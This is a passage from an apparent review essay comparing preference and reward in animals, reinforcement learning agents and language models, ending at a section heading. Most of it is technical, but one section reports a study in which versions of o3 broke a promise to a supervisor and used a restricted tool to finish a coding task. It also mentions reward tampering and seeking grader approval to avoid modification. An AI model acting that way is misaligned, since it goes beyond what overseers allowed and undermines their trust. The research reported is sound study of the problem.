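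An agent with stored values usually takes the action with the highest value. Policy gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly, making an action more probable when it leads to more reward than usual. Many agents combine the two approaches, with a "critic" that estimates values and an "actor" that holds the policy.

Like starlings, reinforcement learning agents can store different values for identical outcomes in different contexts. Suppose an agent learns that one symbol brings a pellet worth 1 in a rich room, and another brings an identical pellet in a poor room. After the pellet, the best action has a stored value of 5 in the rich room and 2 in the poor one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first symbol is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 and the second 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. If the experimenter later offers both symbols in a third room, the agent will choose the first, although both now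 lead to the same thing.

The starlings had the opposite preference, for the symbol that had been the better option in a worse pair, so an agent would need a different learning rule to reproduce it.

### Where the reward comes from

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that in machine learning, the user defines the reward function to encourage some desired behaviour. An animal's brain has to compute reward from the condition of its body. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) treats the two cases alike by counting the body as part of the environment. On this account, a squirrel's brain receives reward for reducing hunger just as a kitchen robot receives reward for cleanliness.

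This is a reasonable way to describe both, but it obscures a difference in how stable their rewards are. Salt changes from unpleasant to attractive when a rat is low on sodium. The robot's reward for a clean plate stays the same unless the designer makes it depend on something else.

Designers can also reward the wrong thing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) points out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to it. A designer who wants clean plates might reward a robot for loading the dishwasher, and the robot might then load plates that are already clean.

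### Consistent rewards and inconsistent choices

A designer can rank fruits consistently by giving a reward of 3 for a cherry, 2 for a pear and 1 for an apple, but the agent's choices may not follow that ranking. Suppose the designer trains a neural network to choose between two fruits, but only offers cherry with pear and pear with apple. The network could choose perfectly in training and still take the apple over the cherry later, because its reward never depended on that choice. Its choices would then form a cycle, with cherry chosen over pear, pear over apple and apple over cherry. An agent that stored one value for each fruit and always chose the fruit with the higher value could not produce this cycle.

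Many agents stop learning when their developers deploy them. The forum post *Two notions of a goal: target states vs success metrics* contrasts them with continual learners such as humans, who learn and act at the same time. An agent that no longer learns will have the same choice probabilities next year if it receives the same inputs, so it would easily pass the kind of retest on which babies' scores were barely consistent. But its preferences could still change with the options or the surroundings. Making a choice can't lastingly change the agent's preferences, as it may change a child's, but it can affect later choices through any memory the agent keeps during a task.

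### When the food goes bad

A small grid world shows what happens when an outcome loses its value after training. An agent starts in the middle of a row of five squares, with cheese worth 1 at the left end and berries worth 0.8 at the right. It can't turn back once it has moved. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the agent learns a value of 0.9 for moving left and 0.72 for moving right, so it goes left.

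The designer then makes cheese worth −1 and lets the agent eat some in another room, as experimenters do with rats in outcome devaluation. The agent learns not to eat cheese in that room, but the stored value of turning left in the row is still 0.9. The table shows what happens when the agent returns to the row, assuming it corrects each stored value by half the error.

| | Turn left | Step onto cheese | Turn right |
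|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first trip | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| After the first trip | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| After the second trip | 0.45 | −0.50 | 0.72 |

The agent eats the bad cheese twice before it turns right. If it had stopped learning, it would go on eating the cheese indefinitely.

After tasting the cheese in the other room, a model-based agent can use its map of the row to work out that turning left is now worth −0.9, so it turns right on its first trip. It still needs to update its estimate of the cheese's value. It can't do this if its developers have frozen that estimate too, even with a better map. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly argues that when agents plan with a biased estimate of reward, getting better at predicting the results of their actions can make them pursue the wrong goal more competently.

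An agent can also change its behaviour at once without planning. If it trained with both fresh and mouldy cheese and could see the mould, it would have a separate stored value for each and would avoid mouldy cheese immediately. An experimenter who wants evidence of planning therefore has to use a change the agent did not encounter in training, as in the salt experiment with rats.

### What a reward function can express

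The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be described as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. This is easy to satisfy if goals just mean behaviour. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, note that a designer can encode any fixed policy by giving a reward of 1 when the agent follows the policy and −1 otherwise. A designer could even reward an agent for taking cherries over pears, pears over apples, and apples over cherries. A reward function that fits an agent's behaviour is therefore no evidence that the agent ranks the fruits consistently.

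Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied which tasks a designer can express with a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step. They considered tasks that specify which policies are acceptable, how policies rank, or how sequences of events rank. For each type, they proved that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward. For example, the task might be to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever of the four directions that is. No Markov reward makes all four of these policies better than every other policy.

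Another of their examples has the same structure as this simpler one about food. Suppose a designer wants an agent to eat fries at one meal and pasta at the other, in either order. Let the rewards, after discounting, be *a* for fries at lunch, *b* for pasta at lunch, *c* for fries at dinner and *d* for pasta at dinner. The two varied diets earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*, and the two monotonous diets earn *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*. Each pair adds up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so the varied diets can't both earn more than both monotonous ones.

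The difficulty disappears if the reward at dinner can depend on what the agent had for lunch. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that reward machines, which keep a simple record of past events, can express such a ranking. Using several rewards at once can also help. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), some set of rewards can always pick out the acceptable deterministic policies. For instance, the designer could count helpings of fries and pasta separately and require at least one of each.

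Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments and found such tasks in nearly every setting they tried. The share of inexpressible tasks grew as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a finite environment or reports that none exists.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, started from preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and worked out exactly when a Markov reward can represent them. The preferences must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) and a fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Together, these axioms are equivalent to a utility function of the form

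u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where *t* is one event, *h* is everything that follows it, and γ(t) is between 0 and 1. The fifth axiom requires that putting the same event before two histories multiply the difference between them by γ(t). Suppose fries tomorrow have a utility of 10 and pasta 6. If eating fries today has a γ of 0.9, the difference between tomorrow's meals shrinks from 4 to 3.6. It can never become negative, so eating fries today can't make pasta the better choice tomorrow.

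Sulis, who prefers fries to pasta except after a week of fries, would violate this axiom, as would any animal whose appetite for a food falls as it eats. But if the observations include appetite, eating fries when tired of them and eating them when keen are different events and can have different rewards. This suggests that a reward function for a creature with changing needs has to account for the state of the creature's body.

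The other axioms also exclude some preferences that animals may have. If the macaques' shifts between gambles reflected real violations of independence, no reward defined over the drinks could reproduce their choices by maximising an expected sum. Responding to similar evidence from people, Bowling and colleagues argue that goals differ from behaviour, so people might have rational goals but choose badly. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that accepting the reward hypothesis means excluding goals that can't be compared or can't be traded off on a common scale.

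Abel's and Bowling's results concern what a designer can ask for. They don't establish what an agent will pursue after training.

### Whether agents pursue reward

Silver and colleagues went further than the reward hypothesis, proposing that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned openings, tactics and endgames in Go from a reward based only on whether it won or lost. They think even a reward for collecting round pebbles might eventually lead an agent to learn about tides, use tools and persuade people to help. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that a single-number reward is insufficient for advanced AI that shares human aims.

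In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that people too readily assume that agents trained on reward will value reward. He defined a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably choose to get the reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without the reward. His argument mainly concerns policy gradients. When a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever processes in its network led it to do so, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Those processes need not include any representation of reward. Evolution likewise selected people for leaving descendants, but most people care more about food and love.

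Turner's claim is compatible with much of what Silver and colleagues proposed. Pursuing pebbles could produce the same abilities as pursuing a reward for pebbles, and Silver and colleagues allow that an agent's internal reward may differ from the designer's goal. The two pursuits would lead to different behavior if the agent found a way to get the reward without the pebbles.

Whether reward is an agent's target also depends on its algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about Turner's essay, cites an objection by the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Some model-based agents, for instance, search for the plan with the highest predicted reward. Such an agent might still ignore an opportunity to tamper with the reward signal if it predicts reward from features of the world, such as pebbles, and its predictions don't cover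 tampering.

Language models complicate Turner's argument in a different way, as he has since accepted. They are trained on text that discusses reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether such a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its training rewards. They used intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these goals. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted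 file-editing tool, and could then complete a coding task only by using it.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

This resembles outcome devaluation, because the researchers changed what the model believed about the reward without giving it any new rewards. A model acting only on fixed habits would not have responded so strongly. The documents might have changed the model in other ways, but across 14 coding evaluations, its tendency to side with the grader against other authorities rose on average during training. Its choices between the other authorities changed little. The method also mostly identified the right authority in models that the researchers trained to please a particular one.

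The result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make beliefs about reward influence a model's choices. It doesn't establish that the late version valued reward for its own sake because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, their measure can't distinguish this from pursuing the grader's approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. They also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

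### Skilled agents with the wrong goal

Simpler agents provide clearer evidence that a policy can pursue something other than what earned its rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which it got a reward of 10 for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the intended one.

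The agent still responded to the coin somewhat, since it missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it would have. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. The actor and critic also learned different proxies. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic's estimates depended on the agent's location. So a value signal found inside an agent may not correspond to what its policy pursues.

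In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, not counting cases where the red line blocked its way. Its preference was fairly consistent, but nothing in training had determined whether colour or shape mattered.

A third agent was rewarded for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key made sense. When researchers tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. It had apparently learned to pursue keys, which were only a means to its reward.

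*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) defines the term for any learning system, not just reinforcement learning agents, and includes cases where the designer specified the goal correctly. One of the paper's agents was supposed to visit rewarding points but learned to imitate a demonstration.

More recent work has tried to prevent the problem by changing how agents train. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one training level out of 1,000. An agent that always runs to the end, and misses the coin in that level, still earns an average of 9.99 out of 10, so correcting it would raise the average by only 0.01. But its regret in that level, the reward it could have earned minus the reward it did earn, is 10. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it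 approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In its grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, though they did not always find the ideal policy. Such methods can help only if some available training level separates the coin from the end.

### Agents with simulated bodies

Some researchers give agents needs of their own. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the agent's reward is how much closer its internal state moves to a set point, as in the model of sodium appetite in rats. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) describes the agent's body as vulnerable, meaning that an agent in poor condition is less able to look after itself. Such needs make the reward more like an animal's, though a programmer still chooses the set points and what counts as dying.

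Reinforcement learning agents that are rewarded for reducing a drive should reproduce some of the effects of hunger on choice. Suppose the drive to eat is the square of the distance from an ideal level of 100 units. An agent at 80 has a drive of 20² = 400. Eating 5 units reduces the drive to 15² = 225, for a reward of 400 − 225 = 175.

| Units below ideal | Reward for 5 units of food | Reward for 3 units of food |
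|---|---|---|
| 20 | 175 | 111 |
| 10 | 75 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |

If the agent's choices are equally random in every state, its preference for the larger meal will weaken as it fills up. Starlings and marmosets behaved somewhat like this. A decoy that changed how much the agent ate could therefore appear to change its preferences, as Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest for birds. When the agent is nearly full, it prefers the smaller meal, so a budget test that assumed more food is always better would not apply. Yet all these choices follow one fixed rule, which is a stable scale of value once we include the agent's bodily state.

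Two recent studies used a simulated world of 36 squares, in which agents must balance eating and drinking against the need for air. The agents use active inference, which selects actions expected to bring about preferred sensations. This is related to reinforcement learning but distinct from it. In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026), drinking restores a third of the agent's thirst range, but each step in water lowers its oxygen by two levels. Oxygen recovers by one level per step on land, and running out of food, water or oxygen is fatal. A thirsty agent should therefore enter the water if it has plenty of oxygen and leave if it is short of oxygen. An experimenter who recorded only thirst and location might wrongly conclude that the agent had contradictory preferences.

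Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, used a version in which lack of air was not fatal. Agents that shifted their attention between needs survived 41 per cent of trials while learning. Agents that attended to all needs equally survived considerably less often, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 16 to 24 per cent. Letting priorities change with the state of the body was an advantage, at least in this world.

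Some findings about animals would not apply to an agent even if it had needs, because they depend on how the creature senses and chooses. The rats approached a cue for salt the first time they ran short of sodium, but an agent with stored values would not. Needs alone also would not give an agent the interacting smell responses that produced cycles in roundworms, or the tubes that may lock a slime mould onto one food.

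Having needs also doesn't guarantee that an agent values everything on a single scale. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a design in which separate sub-agents each learn to satisfy one need and then compete to control the next action. If the sub-agent with the most urgent need always wins, a very thirsty agent will go to a drop of water and ignore a feast beside it. An agent that added up the reductions in all its drives might choose the feast. Experimenters could tell these designs apart by holding hunger and thirst fixed and varying the amounts of food and water, as they did with the macaques' bundles of juice.

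## Choice tests on language models

Developers train a large language model in two stages. They first train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. They then train it on example answers and, in part, with a reward that rises when people or automated graders approve of its answers. The second stage alone can't determine the model's preferences, because graders score only a tiny fraction of the possible comparisons. Probably no grader has ever rewarded a model for preferring a kayak to a horse, so a model that has to choose between them must extrapolate from everything it has learned. Much of the text it learned from consists of people describing what they want.

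### Fitting a utility to thousands of answers

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) tested 23 language models on 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers showed a model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told it to reply with one letter. They asked most questions ten times and also swapped the order of the outcomes. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used a program to select the pairs whose answers would be most informative.

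The researchers then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ turns the gap between the averages, measured against the noise, into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84 per cent of the time.

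Models that did better on a standard knowledge test also had more consistent preferences. In the largest models, the probability that preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) fell below 1 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random answers. The fitted utilities also predicted more of their choices. The larger models' utilities for gambles came closer to the average utility of the possible results, as expected utility theory requires. GPT-4o's utilities changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or buried the questions in software logs.

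A low rate of cycles is weaker evidence of utility-like preferences than it looks when the outcomes differ as much as a kayak and an asteroid strike. The same was true for the mice that chose among very different drinks.

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities in the models' internal activity. They trained linear probes, simple formulas that compute a number from that activity, to predict the utility of each outcome. In the largest models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities did. The activity therefore contains information about how the model will rank an outcome but, as with the macaques' neurons, this doesn't establish that the model uses that information to choose.

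The most widely discussed results concern exchange rates between lives. The researchers fitted a curve, U = a ln(N) + b, to the utility of saving N people from each country, and calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They say that the same model may deny any such preference if asked directly. The ratio is very sensitive to the slope, *a*. A tenfold ratio requires a utility gap of 2.3 if *a* is 1 for both countries, but only 1.15 if *a* is 0.5. A model whose choices depend little on the number of people saved can therefore appear to value lives very unequally.

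### Offering a model what it prefers

Mazeika and colleagues found some signs that the utilities also guide open-ended answers. For example, they asked models which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. But this still tests only which outcome a model prefers, not whether it will do anything to bring that outcome about.

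Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted each model's utilities for four kinds of outcome: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals of various species, and enacting political policies. The utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting with a mean accuracy of 0.944. The lowest accuracy for any model on any kind of outcome was 0.889.

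Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve. Three of the four kinds of outcome combined a group with a number, and the models almost always preferred saving more members of the same group. For religions, where the numbers ran from 1 to 1,000, you could probably predict most choices by assuming the model would save more people. The fourth kind, policies, had no such numbers, but mean accuracy was still 0.921, so a preference for larger numbers can't explain all of the accuracy.

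The researchers then asked the models to write essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The instructions described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three other language models judged each pair of entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised. The table shows how often the entry written for a top-third outcome won, excluding ties.

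| First version of the instructions | Second version | First version won |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Does not | 76.8% |
| Calls the model world-class at the task | Calls it skilled | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first figure ran from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, which is consistent with a small effect of preferred outcomes but not with one nearly as large as the effect of urging the model to do its best. High-ranked outcomes produced no significant benefit in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas urging the model produced a significant benefit in 25 of them.

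The results in the other rows count against several objections to the null result. The models could write better than they did by default, and the judges could detect the difference. Quality fell when the sponsor would fund something harmful, so the description of the outcome had some influence. Zhou and Ackerman also had the models reason before writing the essays, and preferred outcomes still made no difference.

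Another objection is that most of the low-ranked outcomes were still good. Saving one person ranked far below saving a thousand, but a model might have good reason to write well for either. The policies provide a better test because the lowest-ranked ones included a nationwide ban on abortion and wider use of the death penalty. A larger gap in utility did not lead to significantly more wins among policies or any other kind of outcome.

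A model may also treat the sponsor as fictional, or it may have learned to do any permitted task about equally well, whatever depends on it. A translator who wants a charity to get the money might still translate no better than usual. These possibilities make it harder to conclude that the models don't care about the outcomes, but the results would still count against the claim that the fitted utilities are goals that drive behaviour in general.

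The utilities may predict behaviour close to the choice itself, such as what a model recommends, better than they predict how well it does tasks. Zhou and Ackerman describe a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and pattern of refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

### Violations that independent noise can't explain

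Other researchers have questioned whether a single ranking correctly describes the choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven models to compare every pair of items in four sets of 50. The models had to choose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the city with more people and the isotope with the longer half-life.

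The researchers tested strong stochastic transitivity, which limits how far the percentages can vary if one ranking lies behind them. They arranged the items by how often each won overall, then measured how far every set of three fell short:

shortfall = max(P(AB), P(BC)) − P(AC), or zero if this is negative.

If a model chooses A over B 80 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent, but A over C only 60 per cent, the shortfall is 0.2, the gap between 80 and 60 per cent. Small shortfalls arise by chance, so the researchers simulated the average shortfall they would expect if each item had a fixed score and every choice added independent noise of the same kind. In nearly all cases, the models' actual average shortfall was significantly larger. It remained significant when the researchers analysed each wording and order of the options separately, so differences in wording or order can't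 be the only cause.

One of the violations was an outright cycle. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues say their result rules out any single utility, however noisy. That is true only if the noise is the same for every item, and Mazeika and colleagues' method lets each outcome have its own variance. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 15.5. By the formula above, A beats B 84 per cent of the time, but A beats C only 69 per cent of the time because C's utility varies so much. This violates strong stochastic transitivity even though the averages form a single ranking. Unequal noise can't explain a true cycle, however, because the outcome with the higher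 average always wins more than half the time.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model has several rankings and that chance determines which one it uses for each answer. They point out that developers train models on the writing of millions of people with incompatible values. A mixture of rankings predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did. To count the rankings, they used a measure that equals 1 if one ranking accounts for all the choices and rises as other rankings account for more of them. In the runaway car scenario, the measure was 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, 2.57 for human data and 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B.

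The results on factual questions cast doubt on whether these rankings are value systems. Fitting OLMo 3 7B's comparisons of city populations took the equivalent of 4.86 rankings, even though these questions have right answers and involve no competing values. Several patterns of error could produce this result, and might also explain some of the moral choices. The mixture also leaves some violations unexplained. It used only one ranking for Gemma 3 12B on three of the four tasks, yet the model's choices on all four were significantly intransitive.

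### Reading utilities from token probabilities

When a model has to answer with one letter, its internal scores for the possible tokens determine the probability of each answer. Buchanan and Foster (2026) treat these scores as utilities in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. A token's probability rises exponentially with its score, as in the formula that Lucas and colleagues used for children's inferences. But the model first divides each score by the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model answers A 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 per cent at 0.5. An operator can make a model look more decisive without changing its scores, much as hunger may have made marmosets more consistent by reducing noise.

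Economists usually have to estimate utilities from choices, but anyone with access to a model's internals can read these scores directly. However, the formula fits every model that produces tokens this way, even one whose answers are nonsense. It assigns a utility to the letter A in a particular prompt, not to the option A stands for. The model has a preference between two investments only if the same investment keeps the higher score when its label or the rest of the prompt changes.

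Buchanan and Foster had twelve language models choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The models' choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. The models also favoured investments with a higher return and lower risk, and their choices shifted smoothly as the figures changed. They did worst on two tests of whether irrelevant features affected their choices. Moving an investment to another position in the list could change its value to the model, and adding a clearly inferior third investment could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two.

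The second failure, a violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives, is possible because adding an investment creates a new prompt, and the model computes all its scores again. The formula implies independence only when the scores are fixed, since the odds of A over B then depend only on the gap between their scores. The roundworms' cycles arose in a similar way, because the smells on offer changed the worm's response to each smell.

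Buchanan and Foster report that the order of a model's preferences stayed fairly stable but their strength did not, which affected choices only when the model was nearly indifferent between options. All twelve models avoided risk, some much more than others. Buchanan and Foster also trained one openly available model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices then closely matched the target. A measured preference can therefore be real, in the sense that it predicts choices, even if a developer can replace it.

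### Seven moral principles

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as physical care, loyalty or sanctity. The researchers presented six sets of stories of differing severity in two orders each, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They read the probabilities directly from the first token of each answer.

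In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the principles correctly predicted, for every pair, which wrong the model more often judged worse. The model followed such a ranking with at least 90 per cent probability in every pair in only 8 sets, 6 of which came from GPT-5.2. A mixture of transitive rankings, the account that Regenwetter and colleagues proposed for people and animals, could explain 13 sets.

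Wasson and colleagues regard this as partial and unstable structure. But passing the first test in 60 per cent of sets is far better than chance. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of answers match a ranking, so random answers would pass about once in 416 attempts.

The order of presentation is a more serious problem. Reversing it changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of the 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the worst under one order and as nearly the least bad under the other. If the principles always appeared in the same sequence, a model that always picked the first of the two would produce a perfectly consistent ranking in that sequence, and the opposite ranking when the order was reversed.

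When the researchers averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the test for a single ranking and the test for a mixture of rankings. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last, as most people do. Gemini's averages fitted a mixture of rankings, although none of its 12 sets did. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok each had an average ranking that differed from every ranking the model had shown in a single set.

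Averaging makes the mixture test easier to pass by pulling the percentages towards 50. If every percentage lies between a third and two-thirds, the triangle inequality always holds, because its left side is at most 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. An average ranking may still describe what a model tends to do across many prompts, but it's a poor guide to the model's answer to any one of them.

The low pass rate for mixtures is compatible with Chawla and colleagues' finding that mixtures predict choices well. They tested whether a mixture predicts better than one ranking, which it can do even if it gets details wrong. Wasson and colleagues used a much stricter test of whether any mixture fits all the percentages.

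### Why a good fit and real violations go together

Suppose a model chooses between every pair of ten outcomes, and its choices fit a single ranking except that it prefers the seventh outcome to the fifth. The best ranking predicts 44 of the 45 choices, an accuracy of 98 per cent, and only one of the 120 sets of three outcomes forms a cycle. But no utility function represents all the model's choices, because it prefers the fifth outcome to the sixth, the sixth to the seventh, and the seventh to the fifth. With 150 outcomes, a ranking with 94.4 per cent accuracy would be wrong about more than 600 of the 11,175 pairs.

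Accuracy also ignores the size of each majority. A ranking that correctly predicts that the model usually picks A over B, B over C and A over C is fully accurate whether the model picks A over C 99 per cent of the time or 51 per cent. Accuracy therefore can't show whether the choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the model to pick A over C at least as often as the more frequent of the other two choices.

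The tests also treat the order of the options differently. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, so a model that answered A in both counted as indifferent. They argue that models use such answers to express indifference, because averaging made the fitted utilities much more accurate. But averaging would improve the fit in the same way if the model had a habit of answering A when the outcomes were close. Wasson and colleagues kept the results for each order separate and saw rankings change in ways that averaging would have hidden.

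The studies therefore disagree less about the data than about what to conclude from them. A single scale summarizes choices between very different outcomes well, but it is a poor guide to close calls and may not hold when the prompt changes. The same was true of the roundworms' choices among smells.

### How the tests differ from animal tests

A language model asked about a kayak never gets one, so its answer can't reflect how much it enjoyed the last kayak, and it can't grow tired of kayaks. A starling, by contrast, learns what a symbol is worth by waiting for the food and eating it. In the most similar experiment on children, preschoolers pointed at pictures of toys, but they had played with toys before. Choices between tasks are an exception, because an experimenter can let the model do the task it picks.

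Hens and mink had to push weighted doors, but a language model can answer A as easily as B. Experimenters have to build a burden into the test, and it's hard to know what would be a burden to a model. A longer answer uses more computing power, but the operator pays for that. Length affects the model's choices only if training has made the model avoid it. Zhou and Ackerman came closest to a work-based test by measuring the quality of the work, which a model can vary even if effort is no burden to it.

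Wording and option order can change a language model's choices, much as decoys, surroundings and left or right placement can change an animal's. They are also much easier to vary, because an experimenter can ask a model the same question in a hundred ways without it learning anything between attempts. Inconsistent choices are therefore easier to find in models. Infants might be just as sensitive to small changes in presentation if anyone could test them as often.

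An unaltered model, like any agent that has stopped learning, will pass a retest almost automatically if the wording is the same and the temperature is zero. Passing is therefore poor evidence of a stable preference. The great advantage of resets is that a model can make every choice from the same starting point, whereas each of the capuchins' ten choices between sweets could have affected the next. A better test of stability would change what comes before the question, for example by adding a long conversation or assigning a different role, or would compare successive versions of a model.

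Resets would also help test the proposal of Chawla and colleagues. They treated each comparison separately, so their data can't show whether a model keeps one ranking throughout a conversation. An experimenter could ask for ten comparisons in one conversation, then ask for each one in a new conversation. If the answers from the single conversation fitted one ranking much better than the separate answers did, each conversation might have a coherent chooser even though the model as a whole doesn't. But the model could also see its earlier answers in the single conversation and might match them merely for consistency.

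Unlike the animals in these experiments, language models were trained on millions of accounts of what people like and what a sensible assistant ought to say, so a model can produce a coherent ranking by predicting what such a person or assistant would choose. Mazeika and colleagues showed this when they told one model to answer as various American politicians. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump only 0.13, so the same weights can produce different rankings depending on whom the prompt names.

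Shared training text may also explain, as Mazeika and colleagues suggest, why models from different developers have more similar utilities the larger they are. Similar reward training could contribute too.

### Preferences in welfare assessments

Anthropic reports tests of its Claude models' preferences in system cards, the testing reports it publishes with new models. The card for Claude Mythos Preview covers task preferences, trade-offs between the model's welfare and the values it learned in training, and outside assessments by Eleos AI Research and a clinical psychiatrist.

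To measure task preferences, Anthropic had the models choose between pairs drawn from 3,600 artificial tasks, according to *Task Preferences*, an online summary of that part of the card. Across all the models, the best predictors of preference were how helpful, harmless and difficult the tasks were judged to be. Preference correlated more strongly with difficulty in Mythos Preview than in any other model tested. Mythos Preview was also the first model with a statistically significant preference for tasks with more agency, meaning complex work with room to explore independently.

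Anthropic does not claim that these are preferences in a morally important sense. *Model Welfare*, a companion summary, describes the company as deeply uncertain but willing to take the possibility seriously. It also gives a practical motive, since something like distress might lead a model to misbehave. Anthropic combines the choices with interviews and probes for internal representations of emotions. Mythos Preview's expressed preferences correlated with the probe readings, one of several signs that give Anthropic slightly more confidence in the assessment.

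This correlation is better evidence than choices alone, because the readings come from inside the model. But as with the probes for utility, a model that represents a task as unpleasant because people find it unpleasant could show the same correlation without being averse to the task.

Self-reports are even less dependable. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the model put the chance that its interests matter morally at 41 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for an earlier Mythos model. The estimate fell to between 15 and 35 per cent after Opus 5 received a draft of its system card and internal documents. The figure therefore depends heavily on what the developer shows the model, although revising an estimate in response to new information is reasonable and not necessarily a sign of confusion.

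Anthropic's most recent card accompanied Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Announcements* page dates to 9 November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi found few surprises in the card's welfare assessment.

### Whether these preferences are evidence of interests

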